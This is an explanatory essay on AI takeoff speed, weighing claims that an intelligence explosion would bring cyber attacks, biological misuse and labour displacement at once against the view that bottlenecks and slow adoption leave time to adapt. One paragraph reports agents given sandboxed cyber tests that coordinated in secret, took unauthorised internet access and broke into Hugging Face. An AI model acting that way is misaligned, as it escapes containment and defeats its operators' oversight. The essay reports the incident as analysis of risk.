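# Takeoff speed and the risks of a sudden intelligence explosion: cyber attack, biological misuse and economic shock

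## What takeoff speed means and how capability becomes harm

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence that would follow if AI systems took over improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as years of advances compressed into months or less. Takeoff speed usually means how fast this would happen. It matters for safety because a capability that arrives quickly leaves people little time to prepare for its abuse or side effects. The dangers that a fast takeoff might bring forward include cyber attacks, biological weapons within reach of more people, and sudden job losses that drag down the wider economy.

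The idea is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could. The better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Good was in favour of this. He opened the article by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he expected one by 2000.

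Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, breaks the argument into three steps. Someone builds human-level AI, which leads to AI more intelligent than the cleverest human, and then to AI as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The argument depends most on the final step, which holds only if each machine uses its ability to build a successor. A war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could break the sequence. Chalmers allows decades for each of the two later steps, which he regards as cautious, and thinks "within years" is a reasonable guess for the last.

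Good's argument does not determine the pace without a further assumption. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by machine researchers, and that the researchers run on the computers they improve. Then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. No real process reaches infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that such runaway growth needs the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero.

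### What takeoff speed measures

*Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI-safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes takeoff speed from timelines, which concern when advanced AI will arrive. Someone can expect advanced AI to arrive late but takeoff to be fast, or the reverse. Calling a takeoff "fast" requires specifying what is changing quickly, and the literature has used several measures.

The most direct measure is capability, meaning what the systems could do if someone set them to it. Tom Davidson used this measure in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the report, explains that the systems need only be capable enough in principle, and companies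 may still have a lot of work to do before any given job changes.

Economic output is easier to observe. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that much of the debate has since used. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group that reports the test, also gives a version in which output doubles over eight years before it first doubles within two. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now grows at roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be far faster than anything in economic history. He compares it to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, and CeSIA repeats the comparison.

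Takeoff also affects society through, for example, hospitals locked out of their records, people infected, workers dismissed, and regulators left with rules for last year's technology. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, group these effects with economic output under "impact takeoff speed", which they distinguish from "capabilities takeoff speed". For studying harm, it is useful to separate these effects from output. An engineered epidemic would have an enormous effect on society but reduce world output, so by Christiano's test it would look like no takeoff.

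The same events can therefore look gradual on one measure and abrupt on another. The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily for years but remains a small part of the economy, so output barely changes and then jumps. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes ten million digital AI researchers working in a datacentre while daily life outside looks much as before. In both scenarios, GDP figures would give no warning of the change.

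### Fast, slow and sudden

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These terms are still common, but they fit the current debate badly because hardly anyone now defends the fast end. 80,000 Hours reports that few people still find an overnight takeoff plausible, and notes that experiments and training runs take time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the main delay for software, training a new leading model, is about three months, while the delay for new chip factories is years.

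The remaining dispute is between people who expect an intelligence explosion of three to twelve months and people who expect a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years. Most of that range is "moderate" on Bostrom's scale, but Christiano's test splits it in two. A six-month explosion that led to a one-year doubling of world output would be fast on his test, unless output had already doubled over a four-year period beforehand. "Fast takeoff" can mean an afternoon on Bostrom's scale or a year on Christiano's, so it helps to check which one a writer is using.

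The word "slow" can mislead, because a slow takeoff brings capable AI earlier. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that if a slow and a fast takeoff are drawn on one chart, the slow curve is higher at every point, since the slow world has had capable AI for longer. Moderately dangerous systems would therefore also appear earlier in the slow world, giving people more practice with them but also more exposure to them.

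A fast takeoff is also different from a discontinuous one, although many writers use the words interchangeably. CeSIA treats continuity as a measure of surprise. Capabilities that double in a month, then in a week, then in a day are growing very fast, but a forecaster could predict each step from the earlier trend. If a system that had only ever handled narrow tasks suddenly showed robust general reasoning, that would be a discontinuity, even with years of slow progress on either side. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuous jump in explosive power, while computer processors improved along a fairly smooth curve. Such jumps have been rare in the history of technology, which is some reason to expect a continuous takeoff but not a guarantee. Speed determines how much time defenders have left once a capability has appeared, and continuity determines whether they could have started work before then.

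### From capability to harm

A model's dangerous capability leads to harm through misuse only if someone gains access to the model and uses it, and that use does damage. For example, a model might become able to find and exploit flaws in software. A criminal group could then get it through a paid account, a stolen copy or an open-weight release, which lets anyone download the model's parameters and run it. The group could use it to attack a hospital, causing the hospital to lose its records. Any of these steps can fail. Most people with access don't want to attack anyone, many attempts go wrong, and some hospitals keep good backups.

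Defenders can act at any stage between capability and harm. The developer can withhold the model or train it to refuse certain requests, software makers can fix security flaws, and companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. After an attack, engineers can restore systems and health services can vaccinate. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish measures that affect which AI systems exist and how they spread from adaptation, which lowers the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

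The policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) why the spread is so hard to stop. A government concerned with the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, can watch the few organisations able to afford the largest training runs. But the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox is a fixed level of capability, and once one developer has reached it, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps dropping, until inspectors have to worry about anyone who owns a large enough field.

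Toner instead treats the lag as an *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading laboratory and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon have. Toner thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of openly available equivalents, and researchers can lengthen it by improving forecasts, for example by running trials that measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they had before. Much of the work to do during the buffer doesn't involve AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment or writing recovery plans for a power grid.

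She acknowledges that this has limits. If several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, on top of economic and geopolitical turmoil, she says, "I don't particularly like our chances". A new technique could also make models already in circulation much more capable overnight, leaving no buffer.

### The exposure window

A buffer is only as good as the work that fits into it. Count from the day a capability first appears at a leading laboratory. Let A be the time until attackers have the capability and D the time until defences against it are deployed. The *exposure window* is the gap between them:

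W = D − A

If the defence is ready first, there is no window. A is close to Toner's buffer, except that a thief who copies the model gets access well before the general public.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose defences take 12 months (D) and attackers need 4 (A), so W is 8 months. The 4 months matches the lag between open and closed models in a May 2026 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite. If AI progress ran ten times faster and the attackers' delay shrank in proportion, but defenders were no quicker, A would fall to 0.4 months, D would stay at 12, and W would grow to 11.6.

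The window has lengthened by less than half, and further acceleration cannot push it past 12 months, because A cannot fall below zero. The problem is that ten times as much new capability arrives each month, so a window that used to contain 8 months' worth of progress now contains 116 months' worth at the old pace, nearly ten years. If a new dangerous capability used to appear every six months, defenders who had about two projects under way at any one time now have about twenty.

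Defenders would use AI as well, so D should shrink too. How much it shrinks depends on how many of the 12 months are spent on work that AI can speed up, rather than work limited by the pace of manufacturing, committee decisions and delivery.

| Case | D (months) | A (months) | W (months) | Progress inside the window, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Ten times faster, defence unchanged | 12 | 0.4 | 11.6 | 116 |
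| Ten times faster, 3 of the 12 months of defence speed up tenfold | 9.3 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 89 |
| Ten times faster, 9 of the 12 months speed up tenfold | 3.9 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Ten times faster, all 12 months speed up tenfold | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8 |

When nine of the twelve months are accelerated, the window shrinks to less than half its original length, but more than four times as much new capability still arrives during it. Defenders return to their original position only if every stage of the defence speeds up.

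Chan and colleagues think cyber defence could come near the bottom row, since attack and repair are both largely digital and can both move at the speed of AI systems. They expect biology to stay closer to the top. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person. Ord argues more generally that automated AI research would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. These arguments are based on the structure of the problem rather than on a measured D, and the one about cyber defence looks a little optimistic, because organisations such as hospitals still have to install the patches.

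The illustration's most doubtful assumption is that A shrinks tenfold. That happens only if the laboratories behind the leader accelerate as much as the leader does. If the explosion stays inside one company, that company reaches the capability sooner while everyone else reaches it at about the same date as before, so A gets longer. Ord expects the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind to widen. A longer A would help defence against terrorists and criminals, provided that the company shares what it knows and nobody steals the model, but it would add to concerns about the company's power.

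### Misuse and intended use

Cyber attack and biological misuse are *dual-use* risks, meaning that someone uses a beneficial capability to cause harm. A model that helps engineers find and fix software flaws can also help attackers find them. Similarly, the information about viruses that a model uses to help design vaccines could help someone misuse them. Both harms depend on a person with bad intentions, so restricting access, training models to refuse harmful requests and prosecuting offenders all help.

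Displacement, the loss of a job because an AI system now does its tasks, results from using AI as intended. An employer buys access to a model, and it does the work its maker advertised. A better model can replace more jobs. Refusals and account bans don't work as safeguards here because they would remove the benefit along with the harm. The exposure window still applies if A is redefined as the time until employers put the system to work, and D as the time until the affected workers have found other jobs or governments have arranged an income for them. But A no longer depends on leaks or open-weight releases, because the laboratory itself sells the capability to employers.

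AI systems can also cause harm by doing things nobody asked them to do. Chan and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its internal agents cyber tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was milder than what researchers mean by loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. In such cases A is zero, because the system that does the damage has the capability from the day it first exists, so only defences already in place can help.

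## The view that a sudden acceleration would bring all three risks at once

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues warned that an intelligence explosion could bring AI-enabled pandemics, cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and large-scale labour disruption faster than society could adapt. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Several work for companies that sell the technology, and much of their evidence on automation consists of those companies' own figures, though few people outside the companies can observe the automation directly.

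On this view, a company with an AI that can do AI research can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. The copies speed up AI research, and the resulting systems are also good at many other things, so new capabilities appear in many fields within months. Legislatures, hospitals, vaccine factories and training colleges carry on at roughly their old pace. Several crises then arrive close together, and the same officials and money have to cover all of them.

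### Copying a researcher

A human researcher takes about twenty-five years to raise and train. An AI researcher takes as long as it takes to load a file onto another set of chips, so the size of the workforce depends on computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate it for OpenAI alone. Language models produce text in fragments of words called tokens, and OpenAI has enough chips to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks that other researchers had built as a test, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one person's working day. So the workforce is

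10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or about twenty million researchers. Allowing for an error of ten times in either direction gives a range from two million to two hundred million. Leading AI companies employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. It also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which twenty million AI researchers sharing one company's chips would often have to wait for. Chan and colleagues list computing power among the frictions that could slow progress, along with diminishing returns, tasks that are hard to automate and long training runs. They call the evidence on these frictions mixed. They calculate that AI progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation if research keeps producing advances as it has in the past and nothing else slows it.

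They also offer a simpler reason to expect a large speed-up. With a tenth of today's researchers, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so adding many more should speed it up a lot. But the comparison is less symmetrical than it looks, because a company that lost nine in ten of its researchers would have unused chips, while one that gained millions would not have enough chips to keep them all busy.

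Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance at 60 percent or more that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion in which Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent. They agreed that the difference isn't huge and that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

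Evidence that AI already speeds up AI research has also grown since September. METR, which measures AI capabilities, guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* METR relied partly on unpublished data, so outsiders can't check the figure.

### From AI research to everything else

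Faster AI research would cause these harms only through the systems it produces. For all three risks to arrive together, those systems must become good at hacking, biology and office work within the same few months.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew this inference in a statement he posted on 22 November 2026. A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a *Scientific American* report that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. Wang reasoned that AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will soon automate that research and become "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves. He also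 expects them to speed up research on biology, weapons and economics. Nearly every field could accelerate "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor", he wrote in the statement, which TheWrap published in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

In the same statement, quoted in Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), Wang said that models still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He concedes a lot here, because experimentation is most of the work of biology, and "plumbing" includes much of what a firm must do before it can hand an accountant's job to a model capable of doing it. A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check much of it. The Riemann result is therefore better evidence that AI research will speed up than that medicine or manufacturing will.

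The next day, Wang wrote that leaders of other laboratories had already said much of what was in his statement, and that his own point was that "this path is not inevitable". In the same post, which ETV Bharat reproduces in *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on every laboratory, including Meta's own, to use the vast majority of its computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improvement. This would mean fewer copies of the AI researcher. Wang did not indicate that any competitor had agreed.

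Chan and colleagues themselves give a reason to expect different fields to advance at different speeds. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from models that make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the result quickly and cheaply, as it can for proofs, programs and many of the changes AI systems might make to their successors. In biology, the feedback may have to come from experiments, which are slower, costlier and harder to interpret. So an intelligence explosion could produce AI that excels at hacking well before it produces AI that is equally good at virology. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as cyber attack and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, and that society would then have more time to respond.

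### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could speed up research enough to produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They illustrate this by supposing that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. Scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in 1926 and tested the first atomic bomb about eight months later. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of thirteen days.

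MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the damage to come from uneven acceleration, because inventions would arrive ten times faster while people still thought and negotiated at the old speed. If everything sped up by the same factor, including human thought and the building of factories, the compressed century would be no more dangerous than the real one. For example, governments took 23 years from the first nuclear test to open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. In the compressed world, the first test would have come in 1927 and the treaty, at that pace, in 1950, fifteen years after the world had reached the technology of 2025.

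MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" to mean developments that would force people to make consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space and the moral status of digital beings. Biological weapons fit easily into that list, but cyber crime and unemployment fit less well because people can usually correct a bad response to either. For example, a government that responds badly to a wave of layoffs can change its policy the following year.

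### Slow defences and simultaneous crises

Laws, safety institutions and physical defences can take years to establish, and Chan and colleagues conclude that preparations would come too late if they began only after a dangerous capability arrived. The order in which capabilities arrive could make this worse if, for instance, models became able to help with biological weapons before anyone had built adequate safeguards.

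Even understanding what has happened can take more time than people have. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) reports that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face was so extensive that independent researchers needed AI to analyse it. Dawn Song, one of Chan's co-authors, describes the same difficulty more generally and argues that people already need AI systems to monitor AI agents.

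An episode from December 2026 may be an early example of defences lagging behind a digital advance. Three US government bodies issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography and cyber security, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. *AI #197*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, treats this as a sign of what AI can do, but cautions that the situation was not yet clear. Whatever the cause, the move will be slow, because an organisation has to find every place it uses the old encryption and replace it without breaking the systems that depend on it.

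The three risks would also be worse together than apart because the crises would overlap. Chan and colleagues list the dangers without working out how they would interact, but an example with invented numbers shows why overlap matters. Suppose that serious crises arrive at random, once every two years on average, and that each takes up senior officials' attention for six months.

| How often a crisis arrives, on average | Average number under way | Share of the time with two or more under way |
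|---|---|---|
| Every 24 months | 0.25 | 3% |
| Every 8 months | 0.75 | 17% |
| Every 2.4 months | 2.5 | 71% |

When crises arrive three times as often, overlap becomes more than six times as common. A moderate acceleration could therefore strain a government that had coped well with one emergency at a time. The table probably understates the strain, because it assumes that officials still deal with each crisis in six months when they are handling three at once. It also treats the crises as independent, but a cyber attack on hospitals during an epidemic would make the epidemic harder to control, and mass unemployment would shrink the tax revenue that pays for other defences.

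However, different agencies handle much of the work. A health agency deals with an outbreak, a cyber agency with an intrusion and a labour ministry with unemployment. They compete mainly for the head of government's attention, time in the legislature and emergency money. Legislatures can also approve spending quickly. In 2020 the US Congress passed about two trillion dollars of Covid relief within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency, but vaccines took until the end of the year. Overlapping crises would hurt most where the response needs trained people or physical goods that money can't buy at short notice.

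### From fast research to fast effects

The weakest step in the argument is from fast AI research to fast effects in the world. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems that are superhuman in every area might not speed up technological progress very much. Someone would still have to run experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations.

The thought experiment of a century of technology compressed into a decade has the same problem. It divides the real interval between the discovery of fission and the bomb by ten, which gives eight months. Most of the Manhattan Project's money, however, went on plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. Cleverer physicists might have chosen a better design sooner, but they would still have had to wait for the plants to be built. Whether a century of technology could arrive in a decade depends on how much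 of that century people spent thinking rather than building and testing, which the thought experiment doesn't settle.

These delays affect cyber attack the least of the three risks, because attackers produce code and can deliver it over the internet. Chan and colleagues expect cyber defence to keep pace, but they add in a note that human organisational processes could still slow defenders down.

Biological misuse requires physical work, which should delay attackers as well as defenders. But defenders have far more of it to do and, unlike attackers, they obey regulators. The need for supply chains slows the arrival of new technology in general, but it may slow the response to an attack more than the attack itself, so it is less reassuring here than it first appears.

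The delay directly protects workers from displacement. A worker keeps her job while her employer is still working out how to connect the model to company records and who will be liable for the model's mistakes. That protection could end suddenly, though, because a firm that has done this work can often swap in a better model through the same connection. Later improvements could then affect its staff much faster than the first model did.

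A sudden acceleration would probably not start all three crises in the same month. Cyber attacks could come soon after the new capabilities, while biological attacks and large-scale job losses would each face further obstacles. The crises could still overlap, because a labour market may take years to recover and an epidemic can last just as long. The argument that governments would be overloaded requires only this overlap.

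Chan and colleagues also concede that AI could speed up safety research and help institutions steer and adapt, and that more capable AI could make the world more stable in areas where defence has the advantage. They accept that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though they think newer systems are approaching it. They conclude that the possibility deserves urgent preparation, which doesn't require every step of the argument to be likely. If Erdil's 20 percent estimate is right, and there is only an even chance that fast research would lead to fast effects, the combined probability is still 10 percent.

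## The view that bottlenecks and slow adoption leave time to adapt

Fast AI research would be much less dangerous if its results took decades to reach hospitals, factories and offices. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), probably the best-known statement of the gradual view, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this will take decades. They say that benefits and harms come mainly from people using AI, so their argument would hold even if research on AI methods became arbitrarily fast.

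Electricity and the internet count as "normal" technologies here, so the word doesn't mean minor. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compared AI to the industrial revolutions. He denies only that it will transform the world within a year or two.

### From a new method to reorganised work

Narayanan uses software to illustrate four stages in AI's path from the laboratory to the economy in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. Researchers first improve the language models. Companies then build products on them, such as coding agents, which can write and run programs. Programmers adopt the products, clumsily at first and then with more sophisticated methods. Finally, firms and whole industries reorganise around the tools. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades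 and has not really started, even among programmers.

Electricity is the main precedent. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power and kept everything else the same, which gained them little. They benefited once they realised they could send power wherever they needed it, and rebuilt their factories around the production line. They also had to train, hire and manage workers differently. Nearly forty years passed between Thomas Edison's first central generating station and a clear effect on productivity.

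Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals that know of such failures have good reason to test new tools slowly.

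Learning from real-world practice also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI in many industries to develop the way self-driving cars did. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each organisation.

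The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because a capable AI system might help a firm reorganise, which an electric motor could not do. New firms could also build their work around AI from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people take time to change their habits even when a product is free and instantly available. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey supports their distinction between access and use, but it is little evidence of how quickly people would adopt a much more capable system.

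### Weak links

Economists make a separate argument about the size of the gains. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Farming became far more productive over the twentieth century, but people did not want that much more food, so its share of the economy shrank and most spending moved to things that had improved more slowly. Charles Jones calls essential tasks that are slow to improve "weak links".

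Suppose that a project takes 100 days, of which engineers spend 90 on design and 10 waiting for a safety inspection. If AI makes the design work instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days, so it is ten times faster and can never be more than that. If design took only 50 of the 100 days, the limit is twice as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that goes on tasks AI can accelerate, and s is how many times faster those tasks become. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

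| Share of time that AI accelerates | Whole project if those tasks run 10 times faster | Whole project if they become instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster |

The bottleneck argument is reassuring only if slow tasks take up a large share of a project's time and stay necessary. When they take up half the time, AI that does the other tasks infinitely fast achieves little more than AI that does them ten times faster. If they take up much less, the whole project could run ten times faster, which would hardly be a gradual transition. Firms would also try to reduce the delays. If inspections became the main source of delay, for example, a firm would hire more inspectors or lobby to change the rules.

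The limit also does not determine how soon the economy reaches it. A tenfold rise in output over forty years means growth of about 6 percent a year, twice the present world rate. If the same rise took five years, growth would be 58 percent a year. So weak links make the transition gradual only if adoption is slow or if the slow tasks stop being bottlenecks one at a time.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes a similar objection. Even if regulation, or a preference for goods made by people, kept large parts of the economy unautomated, output could still rise massively before those parts held it back. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI automates nearly all work. But Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), model an economy that automates research as well as production, and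 still find a slow acceleration. It makes output only about 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and about 19 percent higher in 2060. They fitted the model to past automation, so they assume that future AI will replace human work roughly as earlier machines did.

Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is lower still. He takes about 20 percent of the work in the US economy to be exposed to AI, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of that within ten years. This comes to 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent on each, productivity rises by

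0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about two thirds of one percent over the whole decade. The cost savings come from experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants. His result is therefore a forecast for tools of that kind, and it would not apply to AI that could do most research by itself.

### What gradual change would mean for the three risks

The gradual view is most reassuring about jobs. As AI takes over a task, the price of that task falls and people move to work that AI doesn't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing part of human work to consist of telling AI systems precisely what to do and checking the results. They also point out that a job involves more than its most visible task. A lorry driver inspects the vehicle, secures the load, deals with customers and does paperwork, and most of this is harder to automate than motorway driving. They still list massive losses in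 particular occupations among the likely harms, and say that copywriters and translators have already suffered substantial losses.

People who hold this view expect defenders against cyber attack to benefit from the same tools as attackers. For years, fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders' deeper access to the systems they were protecting helped them make fuzzers a standard part of testing. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools.

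Biological misuse still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which a better model doesn't supply. Narayanan and Kapoor say that terrorists will probably find some use for AI, as they have for the internet, and that restricting dangerous materials hinders them whether or not they use AI.

They have little faith in training models to refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email looks the same from a marketer as from a fraudster, because the fraud lies in how the user combines the email with stolen details and a fake website. Mail filters and browser warnings can stop the attack whoever wrote the email.

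### Attackers don't wait for institutions

The main objection is that rules and legal liability slow adoption by legitimate organisations but not by criminals. A hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and answer for any harm to patients. A criminal gang needs no approval and can use a tool that fails most of the time, because it needs only one success.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect the labour market slowly, but is much more worried about cyber attacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan reply to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They say their case on misuse depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning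 whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

The concession matters more than it seems to, because a hospital that adopts new tools slowly also has to defend itself against attacks. If it takes three years to approve software for reading scans, it may not be much quicker to approve software for securing its network. Slow adoption protects its clerks' jobs but leaves its records exposed for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and they don't expect a smooth transition. They recall that in the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

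They reply first that attackers have bottlenecks too. An attack usually needs several steps to succeed, and defenders can interrupt any of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five steps and each works half the time. A single attempt then succeeds about 3 percent of the time. The protection this gives depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

| | At least one success in 3 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
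|---|---|---|
| Each of the five steps works half the time | 9% | 96% |
| Defenders cut one step to one in ten | 2% | 47% |

A group trying to make a biological weapon may get only a few attempts, because each one costs money, takes months and risks discovery. A gang sending malicious email can make thousands of attempts. The reply therefore works better for biology, although a single successful biological attack could be far worse. In cyber security, it works for a particular hospital with good defences, but not for hospitals as a whole.

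Kapoor and Narayanan's second reply is that governments can strengthen defences without knowing how fast AI will advance. They call this resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying researchers to report software flaws, building early-warning systems and using AI to test the security of hospitals and schools. People could support all of these measures whether they expect an intelligence explosion next year or not at all. Like Toner, they think withholding models only buys time, which they estimate at a few months at most.

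The case for resilience is the strongest part of the gradual view, since it does not depend on the forecast of gradual change being right. But it describes what governments could do with the time, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little. They say it "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at the legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies that resilience needs. Some of their other proposals do depend on the forecast. For example, they favour encouraging open-weight models, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

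### After the models of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their thesis, but they now grant more about what AI can do. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. They still accepted the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

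In his July keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves, makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but says he is not very worried about it, because no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan gave his reasons in a note that September, after Anthropic published a chart of how far its models had automated its AI research. He pointed to the software industry, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need programmers and release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in AI research, with people handing over any task they can specify and keeping the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. He and Kapoor had found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement in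 open-ended research, but he did not rely on that finding in the note because developers might soon overcome those limits.

His most important qualification, in the same note, is that human bottlenecks keep people in control as well as slowing things down, and that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could end that control. He thinks such loops are a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. The 2025 essay had opposed licences for building powerful AI and mentioned self-improvement mainly as something likely to arrive gradually.

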